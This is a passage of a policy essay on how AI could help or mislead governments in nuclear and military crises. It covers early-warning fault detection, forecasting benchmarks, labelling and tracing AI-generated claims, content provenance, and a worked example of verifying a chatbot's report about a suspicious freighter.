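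American ignorance of what worried Moscow was also dangerous. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board warned that military exercises or movements of forces could set off the Soviet warning system, yet the officers who planned them had no guidance on this. The FBI told the board that some double agents run by American agencies had given the Soviets material that could suggest the United States meant to strike first. One part of the US government was therefore adding to a fear that another part had dismissed as propaganda. Double agents also revealed that the priorities of Soviet-bloc spies had changed, but this information was never added to the list of signs that American warning officers watched.

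Adversaries also have trouble verifying each other's AI systems. During the Cold War, the superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, but a satellite cannot show which model a headquarters is using or what its instructions are, and an operator can change both within hours. If a government announced that its software never recommends a nuclear alert, its adversary would have little reason to believe it. A government may also want its rivals to overestimate its AI.

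Governments can disclose some information without giving much away. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before major exercises involving strategic bombers, so each side knew when to expect unusual activity but did not learn how the other analysed it. Governments could also say in general terms whether AI systems contribute to decisions about alerts, though an adversary would be unable to verify this.

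Information about past misunderstandings is hard to share even decades later. The government kept the board's report secret for 25 years. The National Security Archive reports that in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from an official history it had already published, including Perroots's account of the Soviet alert and the CIA's reply. An official said the department had not been required to tell the public about the removal.

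## Where AI can improve crisis judgement, and what safeguards it needs

During the 1980s war scare, a modern language model with access to all American records could have matched secret American operations with possible Soviet reactions in minutes. AI might also spot a faulty sensor before it causes an alert, or describe how a crisis looks to the other government. Most of the evidence so far is about speed, and much less of it shows that AI improves leaders' judgement.

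### Faster sorting and fewer false alarms

AI is already speeding up the sharing of intelligence. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that the head of US Air Force special operations told Congress that AI "bots" had rewritten top-secret intelligence at the lower "secret" level within seconds, so that drone operators in the Iran war could see it. This helps because people cannot act on a warning they are not allowed to read. But lowering a report's classification often means removing details about its sources, which readers need in order to check the information.

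AP also cites a Georgetown University case study in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. An army could assign some of the people this frees up to check the AI's output, or it could operate with fewer people.

Better software could reduce false alarms in early-warning systems without missing more attacks, which moving the alarm threshold cannot do. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared glow of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. A fault detector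 might have caught the failing chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980.

These filters can also miss real attacks. Software that has learned from past launches might reject a new kind of missile, and an adversary could try to make a real attack look like one of the errors it screens out. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is an attack, which depends on the political situation.

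Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. AI could do this by helping officers check warnings faster. If they can rule out a false alarm in one minute instead of six, they have five more minutes to think.

Some uses of AI are much easier to supervise than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes uses as lower-risk when little is at stake, there is time for human review, the criteria for success are clear, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. A fault detector comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because engineers can later inspect the sensor to see whether it was broken. A program that estimates whether a rival intends to attack meets hardly any of them.

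### Seeing the crisis from the other side

Advisers who want to agree with each other tend to stop raising objections, a failing that the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. A chatbot could raise them instead. Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI model's predictions and a chatbot that played devil's advocate. They found signs that groups were better at judging when to rely on the predictions if the chatbot argued against those predictions. The participants were not officials in a crisis, but an agency could easily repeat the test with its own staff.

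Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis could escalate. The models' inconsistency is less of a problem for this purpose. A planner who runs a scenario 100 times to collect possibilities may find the variety useful, provided nobody treats the share of runs ending in war as the probability of war.

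The most ambitious proposal comes from the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whose summary Erskine includes among a set of policy briefs in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They argue that AI could strengthen leaders' "security dilemma sensibility", their openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear that their own actions helped to cause. An AI system would search past and current data for patterns that human analysts had overlooked. In the example of countries A and B, an assistant asked to explain B's moves as those of a frightened government would have pointed to A's own air alert.

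Wheeler and Holmes support this with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. These show how an assistant might help, but the outcomes of both crises are well known and are in the models' training data. A better test would use an invented crisis, or a real one that happened after the model was trained.

Another brief in Erskine's collection, by Sarah Logan, gives a reason to doubt a language model's account of how another government sees a crisis. Language models learn mostly from online text, much of it in English, so a model asked how Beijing sees a crisis may describe how English-speaking writers think Beijing sees it. People who have lived in China, or who read its government's internal documents, could check the answer.

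A sympathetic reading of an adversary's actions can also be wrong. In July 1990 many governments thought the Iraqi troops on Kuwait's border were a bargaining tactic, but Iraq invaded on 2 August. An AI assistant would be more useful if it gave one explanation based on fear and one based on aggression, and listed what the adversary would do next in each case. Wheeler and Holmes warn against relying too much on such an assistant, because trust between leaders often comes from meeting face to face.

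### What AI could see at Pakistan's bases

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 partly tested whether AI can clarify an adversary's activity. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), General Sahni of the Indian army describes using AI to assess threats, analyse intelligence and review the previous three hours' events. Another tool forecast the weather deep inside Pakistan up to 72 hours ahead, which helped the artillery aim.

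South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that one Indian system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani army units, including their radio emissions, equipment and movements. An officer put its accuracy at 94 per cent. That figure comes from the military that used the system, and it is unclear what counted as accurate. If the system identified 500 objects, that rate would mean 30 mistakes.

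These accounts suggest that AI helped India find and hit targets. They do not show that it revealed Pakistan's intentions to Indian leaders or changed a decision to escalate.

IANS's *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MizarVision used automated object detection on a satellite picture of the Nur Khan air base taken on 15 April. The company identified a new concrete hangar, 50 to 70 metres long, next to where an Indian missile had landed. It judged that Pakistan was building the hangar to make its aircraft less vulnerable.

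Anyone with another picture can check the hangar's size, but its purpose has to be inferred. A nervous Indian analyst could infer a different purpose, since a country planning to attack would also want to protect its aircraft. MizarVision published its analysis a year after the fighting, when nobody had to act on it within hours.

### How AI forecasts compare with experts'

Forecasting contests give a better measure of judgement, because the answers eventually become known. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*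 reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events.

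In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

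A more important objection for crises is that entrants see the current market price on the market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price they were given, and that 442 had done worse. An entrant could therefore do very well just by copying the price. But no market can supply a well-informed price for whether a rival's leaders decided on war at a secret meeting this morning.

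The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, and a team of professional human forecasters. A negative score means the humans did better. The earlier results in the table come from *AI forecasting in 2026*.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
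| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In 2026 the human and bot teams' scores on their 99 shared questions were too close to show which team was better, although nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bot team did better than the human team on questions that asked for a number and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions, the form most crisis questions take, but the samples were small.

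Metaculus did not score geopolitics separately from the many other categories, such as business and sport. The overall results are good enough to justify asking an AI system for a second opinion on a geopolitical question, especially as newer models have appeared since the spring. The results are weaker evidence of how AI would perform in a crisis where an adversary is hiding the facts and leaving false clues.

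Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe how an event might happen and how it might not before giving a probability, and to take into account that the world usually changes slowly. Alarmed officials in a crisis meeting could usefully follow the same instruction.

### Marking AI text and tracing its claims

The easiest safeguard is to label the AI-generated statements in a report, so that readers don't mistake a guess for something a person has checked. When people and AI write a report together, a single label on the whole document doesn't show which parts came from AI. It would be more useful to label each important sentence and show whether the AI copied a fact from a document or drew its own conclusion.

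Such labels can make readers more doubtful without making them better at finding mistakes. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines marked as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Readers may stop noticing the labels if nearly every sentence eventually has one, and some leaders may never look at them. In the University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, the researcher Rebecca Hersman doubts that many policymakers "understand or care about the operations of tradecraft", the methods analysts use.

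A mark is therefore more useful if an analyst must act on it before the report goes out, most obviously by tracing the claim to the original intercept, photograph or document rather than to another summary. This catches invented claims and circular reporting, and the Curveball case is strong evidence of what happens without this check.

Tracing every claim in a 40-claim report to its original source would take more than three hours at five minutes each, so in a crisis analysts should start with the claims that would change the decision. They may also lack permission to see a source. Tracing also cannot show that the source is true, since a claim may accurately reflect a forged document.

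### Independent checks and assigned dissent

If the original information is false, catching the error requires evidence that does not depend on it. The check should use different documents or sensors, and either a different model or none. The people doing it should not know the first answer. A team asked "What did this ship load, and where?" is more likely to find a mistake than one asked to confirm that the ship is carrying weapons. The officers who dismissed the false attack warning of November 1979 had the best kind of check, a direct view of the satellites and radars. Independent checks can still fail, because two apparently separate sources may share an origin nobody knows about, and finding a truly separate one can take longer than the crisis allows.

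Independent evidence won't help if everybody interprets it the same way. One remedy is to assign a person to argue against the group's conclusion. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. But Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

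Israel's military intelligence service created a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973, and the office still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Colleagues can easily ignore objections from an officer they know is paid to disagree. Leaders can make objections harder to ignore by requiring a written answer to the strongest one before they act.

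### Practising with planted errors

Even careful checkers may miss rare mistakes. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A reviewer checking AI summaries that are nearly always right faces much the same problem.

Airports keep security staff alert by adding false pictures of weapons to the X-ray images they examine, then telling them at once that it was a test. An intelligence agency could plant invented facts in practice reports to keep reviewers alert and measure how often they catch such errors, which no one can learn from a real crisis. The planted errors would need to look like a modern model's, since exercises full of obvious nonsense would teach reviewers to trust anything well written.

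The planted errors must stay inside the exercise, unlike the simulated attack that reached live warning displays at NORAD in 1979. Running the exercise on a separate network is safer than relying on a label saying "exercise", which someone could delete along with the other caveats.

Exercises could also reveal loops like the one between A and B. In Erskine's collection, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that the United States and its closest intelligence allies test how their AI systems interact when the systems treat each other as adversaries. If each system raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack because the other has done so, engineers can discover the problem before a real rival is involved.

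### Proving where a picture or message came from

The main technical standard for recording where pictures and video come from was developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. An analyst can use this to check a file in seconds without judging whether it looks real.

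The record is often missing, however. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social media services, and only one told users that the video was artificial. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery, because most genuine pictures don't have one. Even a valid record doesn't guarantee that a picture is authentic. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. For governments, the standard would be most useful on their own satellite images and public evidence, where they control the equipment from the start.

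Authenticated lines between leaders similarly help guard against faked calls. After the Cuban missile crisis, in which some messages took hours to arrive, Washington and Moscow opened a direct link in 1963. It carried encrypted text instead of speech, so no one had to recognise a voice, and operators tested it constantly. A line like this would have stopped the hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 if his staff had refused to take such a call any other way.

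South Asian Voices proposes that India and Pakistan use their existing military hotlines to clarify incidents quickly. This could help if an AI error led one of them to hit the wrong target. But a hotline can confirm only who is speaking, and that leader can still lie or repeat a mistake in good faith. The other side may also not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

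### What the rules cover

American intelligence agencies already have rules that address some of these failures. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also defines expressions of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Such definitions would have prevented the confusion over "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's office. A companion directive requires analysts to cite their sources.

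These standards depend on analysts having weighed the evidence before they write "we judge". A language model can produce the required phrases without doing that work, so a reviewer who checks only the wording may approve an invented claim. The standards apply to analysis, not to raw reports, so a false statement in a raw report may also go undetected if analysts cite it correctly.

A White House framework of October 2024 told national security agencies not to issue analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. It is unclear how far the Trump administration still applies it. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because an AI-written report that a person has lightly edited might not need the warning.

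Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks a commander's options. They think officials have neglected such software because a person still makes the final decision. They propose naming one accountable person for each attack in which AI helped choose the target, and requiring a human to review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also want better testing and training, and logs of the model's reasoning.

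Their proposals would close much of the gap in targeting. They might not cover an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo, since that is not yet a decision to use force. The logs would be more useful if they recorded the questions and source documents as well as the reasoning.

Governments have mostly promised to keep humans in charge of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control this decision, but the agreement is not binding. Chatham House suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or asking leaders to make the same promise individually. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that formal international agreements on this were unlikely soon.

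He also notes that an older commitment was broader. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement didn't mention AI, but the word "informing" could cover the reports a leader reads before deciding. The State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version. A president could keep the promise made with Xi and still rely on an assessment that a chatbot had invented.

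In another brief in Erskine's collection, Benjamin Zala proposes dealing with this problem by limiting what officials may do with AI-assisted warning data. They would be allowed to use it, for example, to plan evasive action or check compliance with arms control agreements. Such a rule would be hard to keep in a crisis, when officials would be reluctant to ignore a warning.

### Checking a report about a suspicious ship

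In a hypothetical case, a chatbot reports that a freighter is carrying missile guidance equipment. The ship will reach a hostile port in six hours, and the navy could stop it before then. In the first version, the manifest lists gyrocompass parts, which ordinary ships use for navigation, but the chatbot has misidentified them as missile equipment because missiles also use gyroscopes. In the second version, the manifest lists missile equipment because someone has forged it to provoke a boarding. The times in the table are illustrative.

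| Check | Time | If the chatbot made the mistake | If someone forged the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mark on the claim | 1 minute | The claim is the chatbot's own conclusion | The chatbot copied it from a document |
| Open the manifest | 20 minutes | It lists gyrocompass parts | It seems to confirm the claim |
| Check the manifest's digital signature | 10 minutes | The manifest is genuine | The signature is missing or wrong |
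| Hear from the assigned dissenter | 45 minutes | Other ships carry these parts too | Who supplied the manifest? |
| Get the loading port's own records | 3 hours | The cargo is ordinary | The cargo is ordinary |
| Call the government where the ship is registered | 2 hours | It may explain the cargo | It may deny the claim truthfully |

The first kind of mistake should last no more than 21 minutes if the person who opens the manifest knows what a gyrocompass is. For this reason, Jenny Davis argues in the same collection for keeping "experts-in-the-loop". A naval engineer would recognise the parts at once, but a specialist in language models might not.

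The forgery is harder to catch. Opening the manifest makes the claim look stronger, and a missing signature proves little if the shipping company doesn't normally sign its documents. Only the port's records are likely to show whether the manifest is genuine, and only if the forger hasn't changed them too.

The six checks would take 6 hours and 16 minutes if done one after another, and the ship would already be in port. But once staff have opened the manifest, they can work on the signature, the dissenter's objections and the port's records at the same time, and finish after 3 hours and 21 minutes. If they are still unsure, they can call the other government and have an answer 39 minutes before the ship arrives. Calling earlier would leave more time, but the crew might hear of it and throw the cargo overboard.

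Meanwhile, a patrol boat could follow the freighter at a distance, which commits the government to very little. The navy needs time to board, so it should set a deadline for the decision at the start. Otherwise the checks can leave no time to act on their results.

Exercises with planted errors would not lengthen the six hours, because they take place months earlier. If reviewers in those exercises had missed four out of ten invented claims, the commander would know not to rely on one person's reading of the manifest.

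Sometimes the chatbot will be right, and the manifest will list guidance equipment, carry a valid signature and match the port's records. The dissenter may still object, but can't explain the cargo. These checks should let such a report through in time for the navy to stop the ship, because a procedure that rejected every alarming claim would avoid false alarms only by missing real threats.
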